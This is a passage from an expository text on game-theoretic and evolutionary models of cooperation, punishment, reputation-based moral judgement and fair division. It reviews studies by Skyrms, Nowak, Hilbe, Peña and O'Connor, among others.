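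Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found this pattern across a much larger set of strategies. Their simulated populations of 100 began with extortion and moved to generosity. They also worked out how generous a strategy of this type can be before selection favours a replacement. By their formula, an agent in the running example can forgive just under one defection in five, assuming that there are 100 agents and that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction.

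Extortion can still succeed outside a single well-mixed population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) report in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that it does particularly well between two separate populations that evolve in response to each other, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, and that it benefits whichever population evolves more slowly. People also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

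### Who pays for punishment

Targeted punishment avoids one problem with large groups, because members can penalize a defector without withdrawing their cooperation from everybody else. But somebody has to carry it out. Suppose ten households share a well, and each could save 3 by skipping its share of the upkeep. If each of the other nine fines a shirker 1, the shirker loses 9 to save 3. Now suppose that a household loses 0.5 in time and bad feeling whenever it imposes a fine. A household that does its share of the upkeep but never fines anybody gets the same water as the punishers without this loss.

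Punishing thus contributes to the common good, but people can leave it to others. Economists call those who do so second-order free riders. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that cooperators who do not punish can exploit those who do. Fining the households that fail to fine shirkers raises the same problem again, since somebody then has to fine those who do not impose that second fine.

A rule that also applies to itself can stop this regress. It requires every household to do the upkeep and to punish anyone who breaks any part of the rule, including the requirement to punish. If all ten households follow it, a household that shirks or fails to punish faces fines from the other nine. No household gains by breaking the rule alone, and while all comply, none has to pay to punish. Such a rule is harder to start than to keep, because a lone punisher among nine shirkers would spend 4.5 on imposing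 fines, and each shirker would still come out 2 ahead.

This calculation does not include the benefit of the well, so the fines would equally sustain a rule that every household repaint its door each month, at a cost of 3 and with no benefit to anyone. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* established the general point. As Anagnou and Salge summarise it, punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour regardless of its other consequences, and historical accident determines which behaviour a group enforces. The price-setting algorithms that punished undercutting are one example. Hall's rule about killing rule-breakers would also preserve bad codes as readily as good ones.

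### Experiments with punishment

Experimenters usually study punishment with a public goods game. Each member of a group receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. If four people play and the experimenter doubles the pot, each coin contributed returns two coins to the group but only half a coin to the contributor. In the version with punishment, members can then pay to make another member lose coins.

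Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran this game under 360 different conditions with 7,100 participants. They varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether members could talk to each other, and compared otherwise identical games with and without punishment. In the first set of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the available coins. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. Groups earned less despite contributing more because punishment takes coins from both the punisher and the punished. In a second set of games, which the researchers used to check their findings, punishment again raised contributions,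 but efficiency fell by less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

The averages conceal large differences. Across the conditions in the second set, the effect of punishment on efficiency ranged from a 44 per cent loss to a 29 per cent gain. Whether members could communicate was the best predictor of a loss or a gain, and it also affected how much a longer game helped. These results count against any general claim that punishment makes groups better off, but they fit the theory quite well. A threat uses up no resources while everyone obeys it, so punishment should work best where members understand what the others expect and seldom have to carry it out.

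People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had people in 16 cities play a public goods game with punishment. Participants in every city punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who contributed as much or more. Groups tended to cooperate less where this was common. One likely motive is revenge for earlier punishment. People can use punishment to enforce whatever they want, and some use it to hurt generous contributors.

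### Whether competition selects better rules

Defenders of the derivation can accept that bad equilibria exist but argue that they do not last, because agents or groups with better arrangements outcompete the rest. This is an empirical claim about how agents move between equilibria, and the folk theorem does not support it. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society selects beneficial equilibria, and stress that individuals choosing separately may not reach one. They add that a society may find a bad equilibrium hard or impossible to leave.

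Under some conditions, competition within a single population can lead agents to the highest possible average payoff. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated agents that play repeated games, copy more successful agents and occasionally switch to a random new strategy. In populations of 1,000, with about 1 agent in 100 switching at random in each generation, agents that remembered the last two rounds reached this payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the snowdrift game and the harmony game. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma like the running example, larger populations could sustain cooperation even when the cooperating agent gave up 99.7 per cent as much as the other agent gained.

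Populations of 100 often failed, particularly when new strategies were rare. A population of defectors keeps defecting until several reciprocators happen to appear together, and a cooperative population tends to drift towards agents so lenient that defectors can exploit them. In a large population, a steady supply of varied strategies slows this drift. Nowak also found that in the snowdrift game, agents that remember only one round settled into a pattern in which one partner keeps the advantage for long stretches. Swapping roles every round was a more productive equilibrium, but it could not invade.

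These simulations are also limited for this question because all the agents come from the same population and play on equal terms, so a strategy that exploits its partners will eventually meet copies of itself. This does not happen between masters and servants, or between two species, because they do not swap places, and Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion did well when the players came from separate populations.

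Hall's evolutionary argument relied on competition between groups, which is more plausible where groups enforce their norms. Members don't benefit from departing from an enforced norm, so groups keep their own norms and remain different from each other. Groups with more productive norms can then grow, or attract members and imitators. But selection between groups favours whatever helps a group win, including norms that make its members ruthless towards outsiders. In a 2007 model by Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, altruism within the group and hostility towards other groups could evolve together through war, although neither would have survived alone.

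Partner choice is a gentler mechanism. *The moral consequences of social selection* describes how people prefer altruists as spouses and foraging partners, so altruists often pair up with each other and leave more descendants than less generous pairs. Cooperators must pair up often enough to overcome the defectors' advantage, which was always 1 in the simple population model of the one-off exchange when agents met at random. Meeting a cooperator instead of a defector is worth 2 in that model, so cooperators do better only if their chance of meeting another cooperator is more than 50 percentage points higher than a defector's. If cooperators meet each other 80 per cent of the time, for example, defectors must meet cooperators less than 30 per cent of the time.

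Agents can use partner choice to reward fairness only if they have several possible partners and can leave a bad one. A farmer who can reach only one moneylender cannot switch to a fairer one. Partner choice also favours people with something to offer, so a kind but penniless neighbour may wait a long time for a business partner. Since defectors have an incentive to pose as cooperators, an agent choosing among strangers needs to know how they have treated others.

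## Reputation and judgement by third parties

Two strangers who will never meet again cannot reward or punish each other later, but other people can. Indirect reciprocity means cooperating with those who have a good reputation for how they treated others. It depends on what *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* calls a group's collective memories, whereas direct reciprocity depends on each agent's memory of its own partners. Indirect reciprocity looks more like morality than any other mechanism in this field, because the agents judge conduct that did not affect them. To do that, they need a shared rule for calling conduct good or bad.

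### The value of a good name

Researchers usually study reputation with the donation game, in which a donor can give up *c* so that a recipient gains *b*. The exchange between A and B amounts to two donations at once, with *c* = 1 and *b* = 2.

Suppose donors help everyone except known defectors, and a donor knows a stranger's reputation with probability *q*. An agent that gives once and receives once gains 2 − 1 = 1. A defector gives nothing and gets 2 from any donor who does not know its reputation, for an average gain of 2(1 − *q*). Defecting is worse when 2(1 − *q*) < 1, or *q* > 1/2. The biologist Martin Nowak's general form of this threshold is *q* > *c*/*b*. The condition for direct reciprocity is similar, but uses the chance of another meeting instead of the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. On these figures, Hobbes's Foole profits from breaking promises as long as fewer than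 half of his future partners hear about it.

This calculation compares helpers only with outright defectors. It leaves open how an agent earns a good reputation, and the most obvious rule works badly.

### Why simple scoring fails

In 1998 Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, under which helping anyone earns a good reputation and refusing anyone earns a bad one. Suppose A meets a known cheat. Helping lowers A's payoff by 1. If A refuses, it has a bad reputation until it next acts as a donor, and on average it will need help once before then, so a good reputation is worth 2. A therefore does better by helping the cheat. But if everyone helps cheats to protect their own reputations, cheats lose nothing by cheating.

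Mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose observers wrongly give an honest agent a bad reputation. On average, one donor will refuse to help this agent before it clears its name, and that donor then gets a bad reputation too, so each bad reputation produces another before it disappears. If observers misjudge even a tiny fixed share of acts, mistaking good for bad as often as bad for good, half the population eventually has a bad reputation. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts how later studies that allowed for errors cast doubt on image scoring.

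The remedy is to consider whom the donor refused. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compare four judging rules. All four approve of helping a recipient in good standing and disapprove of refusing one. They differ over recipients in bad standing:

| Judging rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
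| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, A can refuse to help the cheat, avoid a payoff loss of 1 and keep its good reputation. Of the four norms, only these two make cooperation evolutionarily stable when everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad. Under Shunning and Image Scoring, anyone who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes bad, so bad reputations spread.

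### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for successful rules systematically in 2004. They let an agent's action depend on its own standing and its partner's, and let the verdict on a donor depend on both standings and on what the donor did. This gave 16 strategies and 256 judging rules, or 4,096 pairs. Such a pair, a rule for acting together with a rule for judging how others act, is a moral system. Only eight of the pairs both produced high levels of cooperation and were evolutionarily stable, and researchers call them the leading eight. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four principles that they share:

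1. Good donors help good recipients and stay good by doing so.
2. Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad.
3. A good donor may refuse a bad recipient without losing its good name.
4. A bad donor can regain its good name by helping a good recipient.

The judging rules of the eight systems differ only in whether a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good, which allows two answers, and in how observers judge helping and refusing when both parties are bad, which allows four. Their strategies differ only in what a bad donor does on meeting a bad recipient. The donor helps in two systems and refuses in the other six.

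These systems tolerate a good deal of error. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, cooperation in the running example remains stable if fewer than a quarter of verdicts are wrong and there are no other errors, according to a formula that Glynatsi and colleagues derive. Agents must also care about the future. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that all eight systems are stable when everyone knows everyone's reputation and the weight agents give the future exceeds *c*/*b*, which is again 1/2 here. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, people's behaviour largely fits the four principles, although the evidence is mixed on whether people excuse those who refuse to help somebody bad.

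### A search of a million moral systems

Almost all of this work used the donation game, a kind of prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) examines which moral systems also succeed in stag hunts and snowdrift games. It keeps the 16 strategies but lets the verdict on an agent depend on both agents' standings and both agents' actions. These four yes-or-no facts make 16 possible situations. A judging rule labels the agent good or bad in each, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 rules. Pairing each rule with every strategy gives 1,048,576 moral systems.

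In the model, members of a very large population meet at random in pairs. One observer judges both members of each pair, and the whole population adopts the verdict. Peña and colleagues measured how often members cooperate under each system. To measure stability, they drew 1,000 random sets of payoffs for each of the three kinds of dilemma and recorded how often each system's strategy did better than all 15 alternatives. They considered only dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. In the main analysis, 2 per cent of attempts to cooperate failed and 2 per cent of verdicts were wrong.

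A cluster of 1,024 systems was both highly cooperative and highly stable, with a clear gap in stability between it and the rest. All of these systems have two properties:

- They are *discriminating*. An agent in good standing cooperates with partners in good standing and defects against partners in bad standing.
- They are *consistent*. As long as the partner follows the system's strategy, observers call an agent good if it also does what the strategy prescribes, and bad if it does not.

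There are four discriminating strategies, which differ in what an agent does when its own standing is bad. In that case, the standard discriminator still cooperates only with good partners, the contrite one cooperates with everybody, the petulant one defects against everybody, and the fourth cooperates only with bad partners. Consistency fixes the verdict in 8 of the 16 situations and leaves the other 8 open, so each strategy has 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 consistent rules, which makes 1,024 pairs of strategy and rule in total.

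Consistency matters because reputations are useful only if they separate those who follow the strategy from those who do not. Simple Standing is inconsistent because its followers refuse to help bad partners but approve of anyone who does. In a stag hunt, this lets unconditional cooperators invade. When a good agent meets a bad one, the bad one hunts stag to regain its good reputation. A follower of Simple Standing hunts hare and gets 3 in the earlier table, while an unconditional cooperator hunts stag, gets 4 and keeps an equally good reputation. Of the leading eight, only Stern Judging and a contrite system called Consistent Standing are consistent.

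### Two agents in bad standing

Peña and colleagues also proved that, when agents always carry out their intentions and wrong verdicts are extremely rare, only 256 of the systems whose members nearly always cooperate and nearly always have good reputations are stable in every dilemma studied. These are the systems that are consistent, discriminating and contrite. Standard and contrite discriminators behave differently only when two agents in bad standing meet, so any difference in their stability comes from those rare meetings.

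Suppose A and B are both in bad standing because observers misjudged them, and a snowdrift blocks their road. Getting through is worth 10 to each. An agent loses 4 by clearing the drift alone but only 1 if both shovel, because two people finish much faster. An agent therefore gets 9 if both shovel, 6 if it shovels alone, 10 if only the other shovels and 0 if neither does.

In a community of standard discriminators with a consistent judging rule, the encounter goes like this:

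1. In the first round A and B both wait, because each defects against a bad partner. A gets 0, but observers call A good for doing what the strategy prescribes.
2. In the second round A meets somebody in good standing. Both shovel and A gets 9, for a total of 9.

If A is a contrite newcomer to this community, things go differently:

1. In the first round A shovels while B waits. A gets 6, but observers still call A bad, because the community's strategy was to wait.
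2. In the second round A meets somebody in good standing, who refuses to shovel with a bad partner. A shovels alone, gets another 6 and regains its good name, for a total of 12.

The contrite newcomer does better, so contrition spreads. This happens whenever two rounds of cooperating alone give a higher total payoff than one round of mutual defection followed by one of mutual cooperation. Only snowdrift games can have such payoffs, and about a third of the snowdrift games in the study have them.

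In a contrite community, A and B both shovel in the first round and get 9 each, and observers immediately restore them to good standing. A gets 9 again in the second round, for a total of 18. An uncontrite newcomer would wait in the first round and get 10 while B shovelled, but would remain in bad standing. It would then have to shovel alone and get 6, for a total of 16. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total in all the dilemmas studied, so uncontrite newcomers can never gain in this way.

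### Where the judging rule comes from

When Peña and colleagues tested whether a rival strategy could invade, they held the judging rule fixed. Glynatsi and colleagues make the same assumption, reasoning that a lone dissenter cannot change a verdict that the whole population shares. The search therefore identifies strategies that survive in a community that already shares a judging rule, but does not explain how agents would come to share one. A shared rule is a large assumption for anyone deriving ethics from an encounter, because agents who have just met do not have one.

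In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) model competition between rules for judging others. Each of two groups has its own rule and its own opinion of everybody, and individuals tend to move to the group with higher payoffs. Usually one group absorbs the other. Stern Judging was the best competitor, and a group that used it could take over even if it started as the minority.

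A group gains when its members help each other. It also gains when outsiders think well of its members and its members think badly of outsiders, because it then receives more help than it gives. For two groups of equal size in the running example, a difference in how the groups judge each other counts three times as much as an equal difference in how they judge their own members. A judging rule can therefore spread partly because the group that uses it exploits more generous neighbours.

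Computer programs can also develop a rule for judging others while learning to cooperate. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained programs that did this without a built-in definition of a good reputation, though the training also pulled each program's opinions towards the average of its neighbours' opinions.

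The search by Peña and colleagues covers only symmetric encounters between two agents, in which both have the same options and payoffs. It does not apply to the upstream farm, which gains nothing from a good reputation among the farms below it. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) identifies 128 judging rules that keep cooperation stable in groups, and summarises what they share as "all good, help; one bad, halt", meaning that a single member with a bad reputation stops the others from contributing.

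### Private opinions

The results of these models depend most on the assumption that everyone accepts the same verdict. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In their simulations, each agent kept its own opinion of everybody, saw 90 per cent of encounters and misread 5 per cent of the actions it saw. Helping raised the recipient's payoff by five times as much as it lowered the donor's. Agents could follow one of the leading eight strategies, always cooperate or always defect, and they tended to copy whoever was doing well.

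Four of the leading eight, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging, almost disappeared. Another survived about half the time, but its followers came to regard everyone as bad and never cooperated. Two more survived less than a third of the time. Only Consistent Standing did well, at 89 per cent, but even with it, cooperation rarely rose above about 65 per cent in the conditions Hilbe and colleagues tried.

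Stern Judging does particularly badly because it turns every disagreement about a recipient into a disagreement about the donor, until reputations are no better than random. Suppose A helps B, and two observers disagree about whether B is good. The observer who thinks B is good approves of A, and the one who thinks B is bad disapproves. If A refuses to help, their verdicts are reversed. Under Simple Standing, the two observers disagree about A only if A refuses.

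Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative judging rule is evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions are statistically independent. Suppose A is deciding whether to help B while C watches. C's judgement of A depends on C's opinion of B, which A cannot infer from A's own opinion of B. Since A cannot tell which refusals C would excuse, A does best either to help everybody or to help nobody, depending on the payoffs. Nobody then has a reason to treat good and bad partners differently, so a good reputation no longer brings any benefit.

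Agents' opinions must be correlated, though they need not agree completely, and gossip is one way to bring this about. Wu and Silva (*Gossip Agents*, 2026) found that the reach of gossip also affects cooperation among learning programs. But gossip can do harm when it stays within separate circles. Kessinger and colleagues found that dividing a population into groups with separate opinions tends to undermine cooperation, even if all the groups use the same judging rule, unless people deal mostly with their own group. Compared with the earlier result on errors, this suggests that agreement matters more than accuracy. A community can cooperate despite a fair number of wrong verdicts if everyone accepts them, whereas a few private misreadings can ruin even a system as good as Stern Judging.

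### What "good" means in these models

Peña and colleagues had to evaluate only 524,800 of their 1,048,576 systems, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout a system changes nobody's behaviour. In a cooperative system, a good reputation is therefore whichever label leads others to cooperate.

Still, these labels differ from team badges because observers assign them for conduct, by a standard that applies to everyone. The standard distinguishes justified refusals from unjustified ones, and in the most stable systems it lets wrongdoers make amends. Peña and colleagues compare consistency to the golden rule, except that it governs how people judge rather than how they act. These are recognisable features of moral judgement, and the models show why a community that relies on reputation might develop them.

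However, consistency does not determine what a community approves of. A community in which everybody always defects, and calls defectors good, is consistent. The petulant systems in the cluster of 1,024 are consistent too. Under their rules, an agent that has lost its good reputation regains it by defecting, even against a blameless partner. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, in which people restore their standing by retaliating rather than apologising. The petulant systems are stable in every stag hunt and snowdrift game in the study, and in donation games where the benefit is more than twice the cost.

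The models also contain no moral motives. "Contrite" describes an agent that cooperates while its standing is bad, whether or not it regrets anything. Agents in the models have no way to question the shared standard. Under Stern Judging, a person who helps an outcast becomes an outcast. Many people would admire that person and think the community mistaken, but in the model the community's verdict is mistaken only if an observer has misapplied the rule. A stability test does not establish whether the verdict could be wrong in any other sense, or whether such a label could oblige anyone.

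## How agents come to divide what they gain

In the models of reputation, agents decide whether to help each other but not how to share the proceeds. Most cooperation leaves the partners with something to divide. Two people who haul in a net together have a catch that neither could have landed alone, and we expect ethics to determine how much each gets. The folk theorem does not settle this, since it shows that patient agents can sustain very unequal divisions as well as equal ones.

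### The demand game

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms considers two people dividing a chocolate cake to which neither has any special claim. John Nash's demand game models this situation. Each agent names a share without knowing what the other will name. If the two demands add up to no more than the whole, each agent gets what it demanded; otherwise, both get nothing.

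Suppose A demands a share *x* and B demands 1 − *x*. If A demands less, it gets less, and if it demands more, the demands exceed the whole and it gets nothing. The same is true for B, so neither gains by changing its demand alone. This holds for any *x* between 0 and 1, so every exact division is an equilibrium, including 90/10 and 50/50.

Knowing that both agents are rational does not narrow down how they will divide what they gain. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) imagine Jack demanding 90 per cent because he expects Jill to demand 10, while Jill demands 75 because she expects Jack to demand 25. Both reason correctly from mistaken expectations, but their demands add up to more than the whole, so both get nothing. Yet people who play this game in experiments almost always demand half.

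### Evolution towards equal shares

Skyrms looked for an explanation in evolution, again by inheritance or imitation among agents who meet at random in pairs. The standard model of this process, the replicator dynamics, gives the rate at which each strategy's share of the population changes:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub>(*u*<sub>i</sub> − *ū*)

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of agents using strategy *i*, *u*<sub>i</sub> is their average payoff against the current population, and *ū* is the whole population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse, at a rate proportional to its current share. In the generation-by-generation version, a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by *u*<sub>i</sub>/*ū*.

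Suppose equal numbers of agents demand 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Those who demand 1/3 always get it. Those who demand 1/2 get it with two partners in three, so they also average 1/3. Those who demand 2/3 get it with only one partner in three, so they average 2/9. The average over the whole population is 8/27, so in the next generation the first two groups each make up 37.5 per cent of the population and the greedy third group makes up 25 per cent. With fewer greedy partners around, demanding 1/2 now yields the most. By the third generation about half the population demands 1/2, and eventually everyone does.

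Other starting points lead elsewhere. Alexander and Skyrms ran the generation-by-generation version 100,000 times from random starting mixes, with agents dividing ten dimes:

| Demands that survived | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

Equal division won in 57 to 63 per cent of runs, whether the agents divided quarters, dimes or pennies. More than a third of runs ended in an unequal mixture, though very unequal outcomes were rare. These percentages depend on treating every starting mix as equally likely, which is convenient but isn't based on evidence about how human societies began.

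### A stable arrangement that wastes a third

To see why such mixtures last, suppose half the population demands 1/3 and half demands 2/3:

1. A modest agent, demanding 1/3, always gets it.
2. A greedy agent gets 2/3 from a modest partner and nothing from a greedy one, so it averages 1/3.
3. A newcomer demanding 1/2 gets it from a modest partner and nothing from a greedy one, so it averages 1/4.

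The newcomer does worse than everyone else and dies out. The mixture also corrects itself, because greedy agents average less than 1/3 when they become more common and more than 1/3 when they become rarer.

This arrangement wastes a third of the cake on average. In a quarter of meetings two greedy agents lose the whole cake, and in another quarter two modest agents leave a third of it uneaten, so the waste is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. If everyone followed the rule of demanding half, each agent would get 1/2 instead of an average of 1/3, but no agent can gain by being the first to follow it.

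Random changes in agents' demands could eventually break the deadlock. The economist H. Peyton Young showed that as these changes become rarer, the proportion of time the population spends at equal division approaches one. But the wait can be very long. In the mixture above, a sixth of the population would have to switch from the greedy demand to demanding half before that demand yielded as much as the others. For the 4–6 mixture, Alexander and Skyrms similarly calculate that 1,334 greedy agents in a population of 10,000 would have to try the equal demand at the same time. They were not persuaded by an explanation that relies on this.

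### Meeting one's own kind

Skyrms had a quicker remedy. He supposed that agents meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance. If a strategy's share of the population is *p*, an agent using it meets another agent using it with probability *p* + *e*(1 − *p*), where *e* measures the strength of the tendency. This benefits agents who demand half, since they do well together, and harms greedy agents, who get nothing from each other.

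In the 1/3 and 2/3 mixture, greedy agents now become rarer until they again find a modest partner half the time. A newcomer demanding half also finds a modest partner half the time, and it meets its own kind with probability *e*. Its average is 1/4 + *e*/2, which exceeds the 1/3 that the other agents average once *e* is above 1/6. At *e* = 0.2 the newcomer averages 0.35, so the population is no longer trapped in the mixture.

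In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) object that Skyrms gives little reason to expect agents to meet others who make the same demand. Genetic relatives may cluster, but Skyrms wanted an explanation that would also work for learning and deliberate choice. Among agents who choose their partners, only those who demand half have a motive to seek out their own kind. Modest agents get 1/3 from anybody, and greedy agents do best by avoiding each other.

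D'Arms and colleagues simulated this and found that the trap came back when only the agents demanding half favoured their own kind, at the same strength of 0.2. A newcomer then averages 0.3, which is not enough. The range of starting points leading to the trap grew by about two thirds when greedy agents also avoided each other, and by roughly another 13 per cent when being choosy reduced an agent's gains.

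Alexander and Skyrms produced the clustering without assuming it. They placed 10,000 agents on a grid. Each agent divided ten dimes with its eight neighbours, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than it had. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average. In every exception, fewer than 17 agents had started by demanding half. When agents drew new neighbours at random in each generation, equal division took over in only about 70 per cent of runs, so lasting neighbourhoods made equal division more likely.

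Equal sharing spreads at the borders between clusters. A greedy agent in a 4–6 population that borders a block of equal sharers gets nothing from three of its neighbours and at most 6 from each of the other five, for a total of 30. The equal sharers facing it score 35, so agents copy them. An agent demanding 9 can do better for a while, scoring 45 among neighbours who demand 1, but its neighbours then copy it, and the copies get nothing from each other. In *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* (2000), Alexander defended a spatial model of this kind against D'Arms and colleagues.

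This is a good answer to the charge that Skyrms assumed the clustering, but it works only if agents stay where they are and copy whoever is doing well nearby. D'Arms and colleagues point out that an agent that instead calculates its best reply would demand 2/3 when surrounded by modest neighbours. The explanation may therefore suit early human villages better than rational agents in general.

### Classes from arbitrary tags

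The agents so far could not tell each other apart. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) gave each agent a visible tag, dark or light, that had no bearing on its abilities or claims. There were 50 agents of each colour, and each agent could demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Agents remembered what their recent partners of each colour had demanded, with room for 20 memories. An agent usually made the demand that would have gained it the most against those partners, but one time in five it chose at random.

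In some runs, dark and light agents came to share equally, both within and across colours. In another, after 225 periods, agents shared equally with their own colour, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who asked for only 30. In a third, dark agents again took the larger share from light ones, and the light agents had not settled on a division among themselves. Axtell and colleagues describe this third outcome as a divided underclass under a unified elite, although every agent was responding sensibly to its own experience.

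Tags remove the main advantage of equal division. In a population without tags, an unequal mixture is wasteful because agents who ask for 70 often meet each other and get nothing. When colour determines who asks for 70 and who asks for 30, the demands always add up to 100. A light agent that asks a dark one for 50 gets nothing instead of 30, and this continues until dark agents lower their demands. Dark agents do better by asking for 50 only if more than two in seven of the light agents they remember asked for 50, since 70 × 5/7 = 50.

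Equal division is still the most stable outcome in the very long run, but agents can take a very long time to reach it. Even without tags, ten agents with 13 memories each needed more than 100,000 periods on average to get from a wasteful mixture to equal division. Escapes from the class system were so rare that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure them systematically.

O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, reviews two decades of such models and finds that inequality can emerge under minimal conditions. Agents must recognise social categories, treat people differently according to category, and learn to do what benefits themselves. The categories must also be hard to leave, because if agents can switch, those with low payoffs join the better-off group and the unequal arrangement collapses. A group with more to fall back on when bargaining fails tends to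 get the larger share, because its members are slower to learn to accept a small one.

### How minorities come to receive less

Two groups that differ only in size can still be likely to end up unequal. Bruner identified this effect in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, and O'Connor (2017) tested it in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, using simulations like those of Axtell and colleagues.

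In a population of 18 majority and 2 minority members who meet at random, a minority member deals with the other group nine times as often as a majority member does. Minority members therefore learn how to deal with the majority much faster than the reverse. Whether this helps them depends on what they learn first. Suppose the possible demands are 4.5, 5 and 5.5 out of 10, and everybody begins by choosing at random:

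1. Asking for 4.5 always succeeds and pays 4.5.
2. Asking for 5 succeeds two times in three and averages 3.33.
3. Asking for 5.5 succeeds one time in three and averages 1.83.

Minority members soon learn to ask for 4.5. By the time majority members have much experience with the minority, their best reply is to ask for 5.5. In some of O'Connor's simulations with these demands, the majority was almost certain to get the larger share. O'Connor compares the slow learner to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window, leaving the other driver to swerve.

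The effect can reverse. If the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, the lowest demand no longer yields the most at the start, and fast learning gives the minority a slight advantage, although equal division is then the most likely result. But several realistic additions to the model put minorities at a disadvantage again. One is risk aversion, which makes a small certain share more attractive and tends to be stronger among poorer people. Another is suspicion of strangers. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a minority of one in ten, the majority's chance of getting the larger share rose from 20 to about 85 per cent as agents became more likely to start by making high demands of the other group.

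Amadae and Watts (2023), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, found a similar split in a model of coercive bargaining, where majorities gained in high-conflict games and minorities in low-conflict ones. Mohseni and O'Connor ran 14 trials of a repeated bargaining game with 112 human participants, and members of the smaller groups received less. The experiment was small and does not show how much of any real minority's disadvantage arises this way, but it suggests that the mechanism is more than an artefact of the simulations.

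### Binmore's fairness norm

The economist Ken Binmore gives fairness a larger part in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and *Natural Justice* (2005). The folk theorem allows many equilibria, and Binmore argues that fairness norms exist to help the members of a society settle on one without fighting over it. In his view, following these norms requires no sacrifice, since people use them only to choose among arrangements that self-interest will keep in place afterwards.

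Binmore argues that evolution equipped humans with a procedure for choosing that resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called the original position, in which people judge an arrangement as if they did not know which place in it they would occupy. Binmore traces this to food sharing. Suppose two hunters each have an even chance of bringing home ten portions or none. The tenth portion means much less to a full hunter than the first does to a hungry one, so before setting out, both would agree that a lucky hunter should give half to an unlucky one. The hunters really do not know which of them will be lucky, but Binmore suggests that people used to such bargains could then settle other disputes by pretending not to know their own position.

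For two people with equal claims to a cake, this procedure gives half each at once, without generations of imitation. When the parties differ, they also need a standard for comparing one person's gains with another's, which Binmore attributes to cultural evolution. If everyone assumes that a master needs twice as much as a servant to be equally well off, the procedure can give the master 2/3 and the servant 1/3, and both may call the result fair. Binmore accepts that in the long run these standards adapt until the "fair" outcome matches what the parties would have reached by open bargaining, given their differences in power. Fairness then affects the outcome mainly when circumstances change faster than the standards.

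The evolutionary story is also hard to test. Ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the widespread food sharing among hunter-gatherers, and Skyrms's model yields equal demands without any imagined ignorance. People may also simply dislike inequality. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* models agents who subtract a fraction of the gap between the two shares from their own gain. If that fraction is one quarter, getting 2.5 out of 10 is worth only 1.25 to them. When such agents competed with purely selfish ones, and both kinds learned how to deal with each partner over repeated bargains, the inequality-averse kind took over. These agents care about equality itself, whereas Binmore's need only care about reaching an agreement. Economists still dispute how much human behaviour such a preference explains, and Binmore is among the sceptics.

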